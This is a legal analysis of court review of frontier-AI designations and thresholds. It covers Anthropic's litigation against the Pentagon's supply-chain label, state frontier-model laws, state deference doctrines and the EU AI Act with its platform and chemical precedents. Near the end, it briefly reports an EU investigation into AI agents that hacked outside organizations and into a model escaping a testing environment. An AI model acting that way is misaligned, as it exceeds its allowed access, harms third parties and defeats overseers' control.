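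In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, written the business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The memo's main technical claim was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government did not dispute this, but argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

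Judge Rita Lin found that the memo contained no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, so the designation would have failed even with the greatest deference. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules by having the official who was negotiating with Anthropic write the risk assessment. The day after the formal designation, that official emailed the company to say the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

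Lin also found a due process violation, relying on *Hesai*. Anthropic "could have readily dispelled" the technical mistake if the Pentagon had shown it the memo first. The government had also shown no urgency. But she rejected Anthropic's *ultra vires* challenge to the president's order that every federal agency stop using its products, because Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked the power to issue the order.

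The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas, who also wrote the airport decision, held for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On free speech, the majority reasoned that the designation resulted from the contract terms Anthropic refused, not from what it said, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

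| | San Francisco trial court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | An older defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of contract terms |
| Support for the security finding | No articulable basis | "Ample support" |
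| Outcome | Unlawful | Upheld |

The difference in wording may explain part of the split, since a stubborn supplier is easier to describe as "any person" than as an adversary. The judges also disagreed about how far to trust the Pentagon. When the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of wartime procurement, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

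The September decision may not last. Judge Henderson dissented, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case, but bases this on only three earlier cases in which it reversed rulings for the executive branch.

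Judges have also rejected security findings on their facts. On August 7 a federal court in Washington blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug-services company. Ropes & Gray (2026) reported that the court found all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient. WuXi could challenge the Pentagon's facts in this way because the APA applied. A developer that received an export letter would have to raise such errors as part of a constitutional claim.

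Lin considered sworn statements from outside the administrative record on the constitutional claims, which a court reviewing an agency's decision under the APA normally would not do. A developer with good evidence of retaliation might therefore learn more about the government's motives than it would in an ordinary case. But a retaliation claim would fail if officials had made an honest mistake about the model.

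### Speed, secrecy and a chance to reply

The argument for acting before review is strongest when a delay would make the order useless. Courts have accepted it for seizing a yacht that the owner could otherwise have sailed away or hidden. The nearest AI equivalent is a developer about to publish a dangerous model's weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Anthropic, by contrast, ran its models on servers it controlled and could turn them off at any time. Each extra day online still gave attackers another day to use the bypass, but the models were already available to the public, and warning Anthropic would not have warned the attackers.

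The government has a stronger reason to keep evidence from the public than from the developer, because publishing a bypass would help criminals, while the developer needs the details to fix it. The problem is harder if the finding rests on classified tests, such as the benchmark that Executive Order 14409 calls for. *Hesai* guarantees access only to unclassified evidence, so a developer might be notified of a finding but given almost no evidence to respond to. An employee or lawyer with a security clearance could examine the tests, but *Hesai* does not require the government to allow that.

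Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a broader argument for deference in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. His point has some force when the government is choosing what to buy, since it can normally buy from someone else without explaining itself to a court, but less when the government stops a company from selling to everyone else.

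Lawmakers from both parties questioned Kessler about the June letter. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials increasingly make policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts".

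A written exchange with Anthropic would not have taken long. When the company announced the shutdown, it had already reviewed what it believed was the report behind the directive, and it promised more details within 24 hours. If officials thought even a day's delay was too dangerous, they could have restricted the models first and heard the company's reply that week. The memo about Claude shows why such an exchange is worthwhile even if officials act in good faith, because the people who built a system can often spot a technical mistake at once.

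Later review by a court is a poor substitute. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation on March 9 and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later, on March 26, which is fast for a federal court. The export restriction lasted about as long, so a developer that sued on June 12 and moved just as quickly would have won an injunction the day before the government lifted the restriction. Congress could instead require a prompt hearing after any emergency restriction, for example by adding that requirement to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders.

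## What changes when a state agency sets the threshold?

A state judge reviewing a state agency does not have to follow Loper Bright. The Supreme Court based that decision on the federal APA, which governs only federal agencies, so each state decides how much weight its courts give an agency's reading of state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI models, and all three legislatures kept for themselves the power to change which models their laws cover.

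State courts were never bound by Chevron, as Mondaq's *Litigation Minute* notes. A California appeals court has written that Loper Bright has "no direct application" to the state's deference doctrine, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Was Decades Ahead of Loper Bright on Agency Deference* (2025). Craig found that the Hawaii Supreme Court reacted most negatively to Loper Bright, while the most accepting courts were in states that had already dropped deference or never had it.

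A developer usually can't avoid state doctrine by suing in federal court. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal judges may not order state officials to obey state law. The developer could still bring federal claims in federal court, including constitutional ones.

### Who can change the definitions

The three laws define a frontier model in almost the same way, as a broadly trained model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law is in force, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027.

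| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends changes | Department of Technology | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| First recommendations | Due by January 1, 2027 | Annual reports from January 1, 2028 | Due by January 1, 2029 |
| Who can change the 10²⁶ figure | Legislature | Legislature | Legislature |
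| General rulemaking clause in the law | No | Yes | No |

An agency's recommendation to the legislature does not change anyone's legal duties. If California's Department of Technology recommended covering every model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, a developer would have nothing to challenge in court and would lobby the legislature instead. If the legislature adopted the recommendation, the threshold would be part of a statute, and the developer could argue that it was unconstitutional but not that the agency had explained it badly.

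This arrangement avoids most disputes over agency authority, but it makes the threshold slow to change. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some dangerous models may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's legislators acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

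SB 53 also steers the department toward a compute threshold. When the department recommends a definition, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. A compute threshold does better than a capability threshold on all three.

New York's office has more power. The amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) and signed in March lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could not change the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because an agency's rule can't override the statute it implements, but it could probably write rules on how to count the operations.

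Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and spends another 3 × 10²⁵ running an older model to write training text for it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the law covers the new model only if producing the text counts as part of training. None of the three statutes mentions this kind of computing, and a developer could avoid a lot of compliance work by successfully arguing that it doesn't count.

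Officials in all three states can make a binding choice in one narrow area. They may designate federal incident-reporting rules that a developer can follow instead of the state's, if the federal rules are substantially equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the agency to publish its designations on its website, while the other two states provide for regulations.

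### Thresholds written by the developers

Under the three laws, developers write their own capability thresholds. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, including the thresholds it uses. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

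If a company promised extra security for any model that completes at least half of its hacking tasks, and then released a model that scored 52% without that security, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case. The court would interpret the company's document, with no agency finding to defer to. The company could make such a case harder to bring by describing its thresholds vaguely, but New York's law requires a description "in detail", which gives its office some basis for objecting.

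AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) recommends mandatory transparency as the starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback is that two companies could set very different thresholds for the same danger and both comply.

### How courts in the three states treat agencies

California's leading case is *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha stored musical instruments in a California warehouse and gave some away to people in other states. The tax board charged it use tax, relying on a short summary of its lawyers' opinions. An appeals court treated that summary as decisive. The California Supreme Court sent the case back because the appeals court should have interpreted the tax law itself.

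The court distinguished two kinds of agency rules. When the legislature has delegated lawmaking power to an agency, the rules made under that power have "the dignity of statutes", and a judge checks only that a rule is within the delegated power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. When an agency merely interprets a statute, the judge decides what the statute means and gives the agency's view whatever weight the circumstances justify, using factors much like Skidmore's. The agency's view also gets more weight when the statute's wording is technical or open-ended.

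California's attorney general would probably get little help from Yamaha on how to count operations. No California agency has general power to make rules under SB 53, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. In a 1976 tax case that the Yamaha court discussed at length, the justices dismissed a similar argument as merely the agency's "litigating position".

California courts may still be friendlier to agencies than federal courts are, according to a Bloomberg Law article, partly because challengers have less chance to choose a sympathetic judge in the state system. The article acknowledges that nobody has counted outcomes under Yamaha as scholars have for the federal courts.

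A court can also invalidate a rule on procedural grounds even if its substance is lawful. In *Western States Petroleum etc. v. State Bd. of Equalization* (2013), oil companies challenged a new method of valuing refineries for property tax. The California Supreme Court found the method lawful but held the rule invalid because the board had not adequately assessed its economic impact. A California agency that set a capability threshold would need to estimate the threshold's cost to developers.

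New York's courts divide questions differently. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), the state's highest court said that judges defer to an agency when interpreting a statute requires knowledge of how an industry operates or an evaluation of factual data, but give the agency's reading little weight when the question is only what the statute means. The state's insurance superintendent had read a no-fault insurance law as limiting payments for lost earnings to $800 a month. The court read the law for itself and concluded that the limit was $1,000.

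The superintendent's successor now runs the department that contains the new AI office. If that office adopted a rule that producing training text counts as training, it would argue that the question depends on how developers build models, while the developer would argue that it depends on the ordinary meaning of "trained". The office's argument seems somewhat better, because a dictionary can't show where training begins in a process with several stages. New York judges also uphold technical rules unless the challenger proves that they lack a rational basis.

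The office would have a much weaker legal case if it tried to impose the 50% line on every developer. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's ban on selling sugary drinks in cups larger than 16 ounces. The court held that the city's health board had made its own choice among public health, economic cost and personal freedom, without guidance from legislators. By analogy, a developer would argue that the RAISE Act leaves each company to define its thresholds, and that an office with power to "implement" the law can't replace them with its own. The law's history supports that argument, because the version legislators passed in 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the 2026 amendment dropped the prohibition.

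Illinois courts decide for themselves what a statute means but give substantial weight to the responsible agency's reading if the text is ambiguous. They usually cite *Illinois Consolidated Telephone Co. v. Illinois Commerce Commission* (1983), which describes agencies as an informed source on what the legislature intended. The Illinois Supreme Court has also adopted a test much like *State Farm*'s for deciding whether an agency acted arbitrarily.

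Illinois judges do reject rules that oversimplify a statute. In *Hartney Fuel Oil v. Hamer* (2013), the Illinois Supreme Court invalidated a revenue department rule that determined which local sales tax applied solely by where the seller accepted orders, because the statute required considering the seller's activities as a whole. The court's reasoning resembles Judge Elrod's limit on proxies in the overtime case.

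### States that have ended deference

The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026) uses a map from September 2025 to sort the states into four groups by how much their courts defer to agencies. Courts in 22 states give the most deference, some under rules similar to Chevron. Courts in seven states may defer if the agency's reading is reasonable, and courts in six may give that reading some weight, as under Skidmore. Courts in the remaining 15 give no deference.

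In a growing number of states, courts do not defer to agencies' interpretations of statutes. Mondaq lists seven states that ended or significantly limited deference in 2025: North Carolina, Missouri, Louisiana, Oklahoma, Texas, Utah and Kentucky. Cavanaugh (2026), in *With Chevron gone, states must finish the job on judicial deference*, counted 19 states without it by February. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against deference, published Cavanaugh's article on its website, and the two counts may classify some states differently.

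Some of these states go further than Loper Bright. According to Thomson Reuters' *States' Retreat from Judicial Deference Creates Leverage in Tax Disputes*, the new laws typically require a judge who still finds a statute ambiguous to rule against expanding the agency's power. A federal judge must choose the best reading, even if it favors the agency and is only slightly better than the alternative. Under such a state law, a developer could win a close case by showing that "dangerous" remains ambiguous.

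### The 50% line in Illinois and Kansas

Suppose Illinois and Kansas both enact the hypothetical statute on "dangerous cyber capability". Each law leaves the term undefined and gives a state agency only a general power to make rules. Each agency adopts the 50% threshold and applies it to the 52% model.

In Illinois, the judge would probably find "dangerous" ambiguous and give substantial weight to the agency's view. The developer would cite *Hartney* and argue that one test score can't replace a broader judgment about danger. The agency could answer that the sales tax statute in *Hartney* already had a settled meaning, while "dangerous cyber capability" has none. If the agency had evidence linking scores above half to real break-ins, it would have a good chance of keeping both the threshold and the finding.

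Kansas courts would not give the agency that advantage. In a 2013 workers' compensation case, the Kansas Supreme Court said that deference to agencies' readings of statutes had been "permanently relegated to the history books". The judge would decide independently what "dangerous" means and might treat the 52% score only as evidence. The agency could still win, because Kansas courts uphold factual findings supported by substantial evidence, but it would need evidence about what this particular model can do to a network.

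The difference would mostly disappear if both statutes covered models with "dangerous cyber capability, as defined by the agency by regulation". Even a Kansas judge who read that phrase without deferring to the agency would conclude that the legislature had let the agency choose the definition.

Winning in Kansas might not help the developer much. Companies usually release a model nationwide, and the Illinois finding would still apply in that state. Unless the developer could keep Illinois users off the model, it would have to comply with the state's law or overturn the finding in an Illinois court.

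### Federal preemption

A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. If Congress did that for frontier models, the three state definitions would have no effect, and New York's office would have nothing to implement. State agencies could keep recommending new definitions, but legislatures could not enact them. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. A narrower federal law might override the states' incident-reporting duties but not their rules on safety frameworks.

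As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act, which has a preemption clause, or any other AI bill that could override state law. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as Jones Walker noted. The order can't override a state statute by itself; that requires a court ruling or an act of Congress.

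Loper Bright would matter again in a preemption dispute. If the Commerce Department claimed that a federal AI statute displaced New York's law, the court would have to interpret that statute, and Craig found that state courts treat Loper Bright as relevant in cases involving federal law.

A federal definition could also influence California without preempting state law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the state law's purposes. The department must also consider thresholds in federal guidance, which will be difficult for the NSA's threshold if the administration keeps it secret.

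## How do the EU's courts review the Commission's designations?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can place a named AI model in a regulated class, and the developer can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The judges interpret the law for themselves, as American judges now do, but they overturn a complex technical judgment only for a plain error, known as a "manifest error of assessment". They do not appear to have ruled yet on any decision about an AI model's capabilities, so the predictions below rest on analogies to online platforms, which the Commission designates mainly by size, and to hazardous chemicals.

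### How a model enters the class

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Developers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways a model can fall into this class.

A model qualifies automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

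The EU therefore uses a capability threshold, with a compute threshold as a shortcut. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that passing the compute threshold is sufficient but not necessary for coverage, whereas under the temporary definition in Executive Order 14110 it was both.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that the Commission expects the capability threshold to change as models improve. A model that solves 52% of a set of hacking tasks might be among the most advanced when it comes out and far behind a year later. The Commission also doesn't have to prove that such a model is dangerous, because the Act ties systemic risk to the highest capabilities.

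When it designates a model, the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. They cover the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, reach within the EU market and the number of registered end users. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. In advice on AI agents, the Commission noted that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The 52% score would therefore be one piece of evidence among several.

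The Commission can change the compute figure, add benchmarks and update the Annex XIII criteria by delegated act, a general rule that the EU legislature has authorized it to make and that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. An American agency would rarely have such clear authority to change a threshold. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act may change only the non-essential elements of a law, a limit that resembles the American nondelegation doctrine.

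### Notification and rebuttal

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects developers to estimate how much compute they will use before the main training run begins, so the duty can arise before there is a model to test.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The guidelines place the burden of proof on the developer and say it should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it reply. The final decision must include reasons. The developer's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the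 Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Suppose the developer used 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train the 52% model. The developer could show that the leading models solve 90% of the same tasks and that its own model also lags on general benchmarks. The hacking score alone would probably not be enough, because a model can be mediocre at hacking and still match the best models at most other tasks.

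The developer would have more trouble if it relied on the model's refusal of hacking requests. In its guidelines, the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it considers that a risk still exists if the developer has to control it. The developer could reply that refusals trained into a model are among its "specific characteristics". The guidelines don't bind developers, and the Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission's view seems better, because the Act requires developers in the class to reduce risks, and it would be odd if doing so released them from the class.

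If the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII, the duties start when it informs the developer. If the developer should have notified the Commission but didn't, the duties start from the moment the model met the condition, and the Commission can impose a fine. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after an Annex XIII designation at the earliest, and only for objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. A complaint that the Commission misread the original test would therefore have to go to court.

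If the Commission rejects a developer's rebuttal, the developer also has a decision to challenge. A model above 10²⁵ operations enters the class without a Commission decision, so a developer that notifies the Commission but submits no arguments probably has nothing for a court to annul.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under the AI Act or any ruling on a rebuttal. The official text still included the figure of 10²⁵ operations after the Act's July amendments.

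Governments have disputed that figure for some time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

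The rebuttal becomes more important when the threshold is outdated. If most models above 10²⁵ operations are no longer among the most advanced, most of their developers have a good argument for rebuttal, even though the Act reserves that procedure for exceptions. The Commission could solve this problem with a delegated act, and it already has material to support one. European Commission (2025) lists six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

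The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model, fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It prefers to start with technical talks.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. The incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. But the Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its main training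 run, and expects safety work throughout. If either company contests the Commission's position, the courts will have to decide what the definition means.

Hetzscholdt (2026) reported in a newsletter post, *EU designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox for enhanced Digital Services Act scrutiny*, that on August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because it has more than 45 million users in the EU. That designation would fall under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, and would not depend on what the model can do.

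### What the judges check

A developer normally has two months and ten days to bring an action for annulment before the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its power. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

EU judges decide for themselves what a law means and have no equivalent of Chevron deference. They may find the Commission's guidelines useful, but are not bound by them. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), however, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A developer could therefore use the AI guidelines against the Commission, for example if the Commission refused to consider a type of benchmark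 evidence that it had invited.

The EU's courts review complex technical judgments for manifest error, a stricter test than its name suggests. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant information, and whether it can support the conclusion. American judges check much the same things under the *State Farm* test.

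Procedure matters more when the Commission has wide discretion. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope without paying duty, which the law allowed only if European manufacturers made nothing equivalent. The Commission, relying on a group of experts, decided that an equivalent existed. The Court of Justice held the decision invalid, partly because the experts lacked the necessary technical knowledge and the university had had no chance to explain its needs. A model's designation could similarly be held invalid if the Commission relied on advisers who had never evaluated a model.

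The EU's courts also allow precautionary measures. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although the EU's scientific committee had not found that it posed an immediate risk to people. The court held that EU institutions could depart from the committee's opinion if they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality, but could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The D.C. Circuit took a similar position this year when it held that the danger from two industrial chemicals had to be real but did not have to be certain.

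The EU treaties require the Commission to give reasons clear enough for the company to understand the decision and for a court to review it. The Commission's lawyers generally can't supply missing reasons once the case is in court, and US agencies face the same limit.

### Zalando's 83 million visitors

The first court judgment on a platform designation under the DSA concerned Zalando, a German online fashion store. The DSA imposes extra duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In April 2023 the Commission designated Zalando based on a count of more than 83 million users.

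Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other merchants, and only hosting the other merchants' sales makes it an online platform. The company estimated from those merchants' share of sales that around 30 million of its users used that part of the business. The General Court rejected this estimate in case T-348/23, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025). Under the law, anyone who sees other merchants' information counts as a user, whether or not they buy anything. Zalando often showed a single page for a product that it and other merchants both sold, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Because Zalando could not separate the people who had seen other merchants' information from those who had not, the Commission could count them all.

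To fall below the threshold and escape the designation, Zalando would have needed a reliable method showing that more than 38 million of its 83 million visitors never saw another merchant's information. The size of that figure shows how much the burden of proof mattered. The court held that a company with no reliable way to tell who saw this information must count all its visitors. It didn't find that all 83 million had actually seen it.

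A similar problem could arise with training compute. Under *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, computing used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the total, while the three American state laws don't specify whether it does. Suppose a developer used 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to produce training text for two models and to train one of them, and claims that only 0.9 × 10²⁵ count toward that model. If its records don't show which operations count toward that model, the Commission could cite Zalando and count all 1.6 × 10²⁵. The analogy is fairly close, because both laws make the company responsible for producing the figure.

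Zalando also argued that the counting rule was too vague because the Commission had never adopted a delegated act explaining it. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) reports that the court rejected this argument because rules must be clear but need not remove all doubt, and a company can choose its own method as long as it is reliable and does not underestimate the number of users. The court would probably also reject a complaint from AI developers that the Commission has not defined "high-impact capabilities" with a benchmark. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice (C-724/25 P).

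### Amazon's attack on the threshold itself

In case T-367/23, Amazon argued that the threshold of 45 million users was unlawful because online stores do not create the social risks associated with social networks. It did not dispute that its store exceeded the threshold. The General Court allowed Amazon to challenge the law indirectly, as the legal basis of its designation, but dismissed the case on November 19, 2025.

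According to Pingen (2025), in *GC*, the court reasoned that the EU legislature has wide discretion in designing rules for systemic risks, and that a store as large as Amazon's can expose very large numbers of people to dangerous or illegal products. The court accepted that the duties heavily burdened Amazon's freedom to conduct its business, but found them justified and not manifestly inappropriate. It also accepted that Amazon would have to disclose some confidential information, but noted the safeguards around that duty. Amazon could appeal on points of law.

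A developer could challenge the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the same way but would probably lose. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, but no rougher than the number of users is for harm. AI developers can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. Amazon had no such option, so the AI threshold is easier for the Commission to defend.

The developer might do slightly better by arguing that the figure has become unlawful because it is out of date. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. If the Commission kept an old figure against the advice of its own experts, the developer could argue that it had neglected this duty. But deciding whether an amendment is necessary requires technical judgment, so a court would look only for a manifest error.

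### ByteDance and the presumption

The AI Act's rebuttal procedure closely follows one in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for large technology companies. The DMA presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it passes thresholds for financial size and number of users. The company can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" not a gatekeeper, and the AI Act uses the same words.

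ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used this procedure unsuccessfully. The Commission designated it in September 2023, and the General Court upheld the designation in July 2024 (T-1077/23). ByteDance argued that its high market value came mostly from China. The court answered that the value still reflected its financial strength and its potential to earn money from its many European users. ByteDance also described TikTok as a challenger to established networks. The court found that this had been true in 2018, but that TikTok had since grown to about half the size of Facebook, even after its rivals launched competing video services.

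The court also approved the standard of proof, which required ByteDance's evidence to make it highly plausible that the presumption was wrong. The judges found some errors in the Commission's assessment but upheld the decision because they did not affect the result. ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice (C-627/24 P).

Rebuttals can succeed. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not the relevant kind of gateway, even though they met the DMA's thresholds.

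An AI developer could argue, as ByteDance could not, that the Commission borrowed a test meant for quick screening and used it for the final decision. Under the DMA, the Commission may reject a company's arguments quickly if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, and may open a fuller investigation if they do. The Commission's AI guidelines use almost the same phrase, but the AI Act contains neither the phrase nor a second stage. Whether the Commission may use the test this way is a question of law, which a court would decide without deference. The Commission could reply that both laws require the company to "demonstrate" its case, and that this already implies strong evidence.

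### A counting method in the wrong kind of act

In September 2025, the Commission lost two cases, brought by Meta (T-55/24) and TikTok (T-58/24), over the fee that very large platforms pay for their own supervision. Each platform's fee depends partly on how many users it has. The Commission had developed a common method for counting users and attached it to the individual decisions that set the fees for 2023.

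The General Court annulled the decisions on both companies' fees. It held that the counting method was an essential part of calculating the fee, and that the DSA required the Commission to adopt it by delegated act. The court did not find that the method produced wrong numbers. It kept the fees in effect for up to 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

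A week earlier, the Commission had won against Zalando without a delegated act on counting. The cases are consistent because the Zalando decision relied on the company's own total and required only that any smaller figure be reliable, whereas in the fee cases the Commission imposed its own method on everyone. The day before the fee judgments, A&L Goodbody had suggested that the Zalando decision eased some of the pressure on the Commission to adopt a delegated act.

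The fee judgments would matter if the Commission wanted a fixed threshold for hacking ability, because Article 51 requires it to use delegated acts to change the thresholds and add benchmarks. If it announced in guidelines that any model solving 50% of a named set of tasks has high-impact capabilities, and then applied that threshold automatically, a developer could argue that it had used the wrong kind of act. The Commission would be safer citing the 52% score in a single designation, together with the other Annex XIII criteria. But if it designated one model after another at exactly 50%, it would start to look as if it were applying a rule it had never formally adopted.

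### Titanium dioxide and the density of dust

The closest analogy to a dispute over a capability finding is a case about titanium dioxide, a white pigment common in paint, plastics and other products. In 2020 the Commission published a delegated regulation classifying certain powders of the pigment as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled. The Commission relied on an opinion from the EU chemicals agency's Committee for Risk Assessment, which had given considerable weight to a study in which rats developed lung tumors after breathing the dust.

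Scientists treat such studies with caution if the animals inhaled more dust than their lungs could clear, because almost any dust might then do damage. The committee therefore calculated how much space the particles took up in the rats' lungs, and concluded that the overload was acceptable. It used the density of individual particles. But the particles tend to stick together in clumps with gaps between them, which are less dense, so the same weight of dust takes up more space.

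The companies that sued pointed this out, and in November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification (T-279/20 and two joined cases). It held that the committee had not considered every factor relevant to calculating the overload. The committee's conclusion that the study was reliable was therefore implausible, and the Commission had made a manifest error by following it. The court also held that the law covers only substances with an intrinsic property of causing cancer, whereas the harm here came from large amounts of respirable dust.

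France and the Commission appealed, arguing among other things that the General Court had substituted its own view of the science for the committee's. On August 1, 2025, the Court of Justice dismissed the appeals (C-71/23 P and C-82/23 P), holding that the General Court was entitled to find that the committee had left out a relevant factor.

The General Court had annulled another classification in 2015 for a similar reason, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2017. The Commission had classified a kind of coal tar pitch as toxic to aquatic life because it assumed that certain harmful components, which made up 9.2% of the pitch, would dissolve completely in water. According to the file, at most 0.0014% of the pitch dissolved, so the Commission had overestimated the amount by a factor of more than 6,000.

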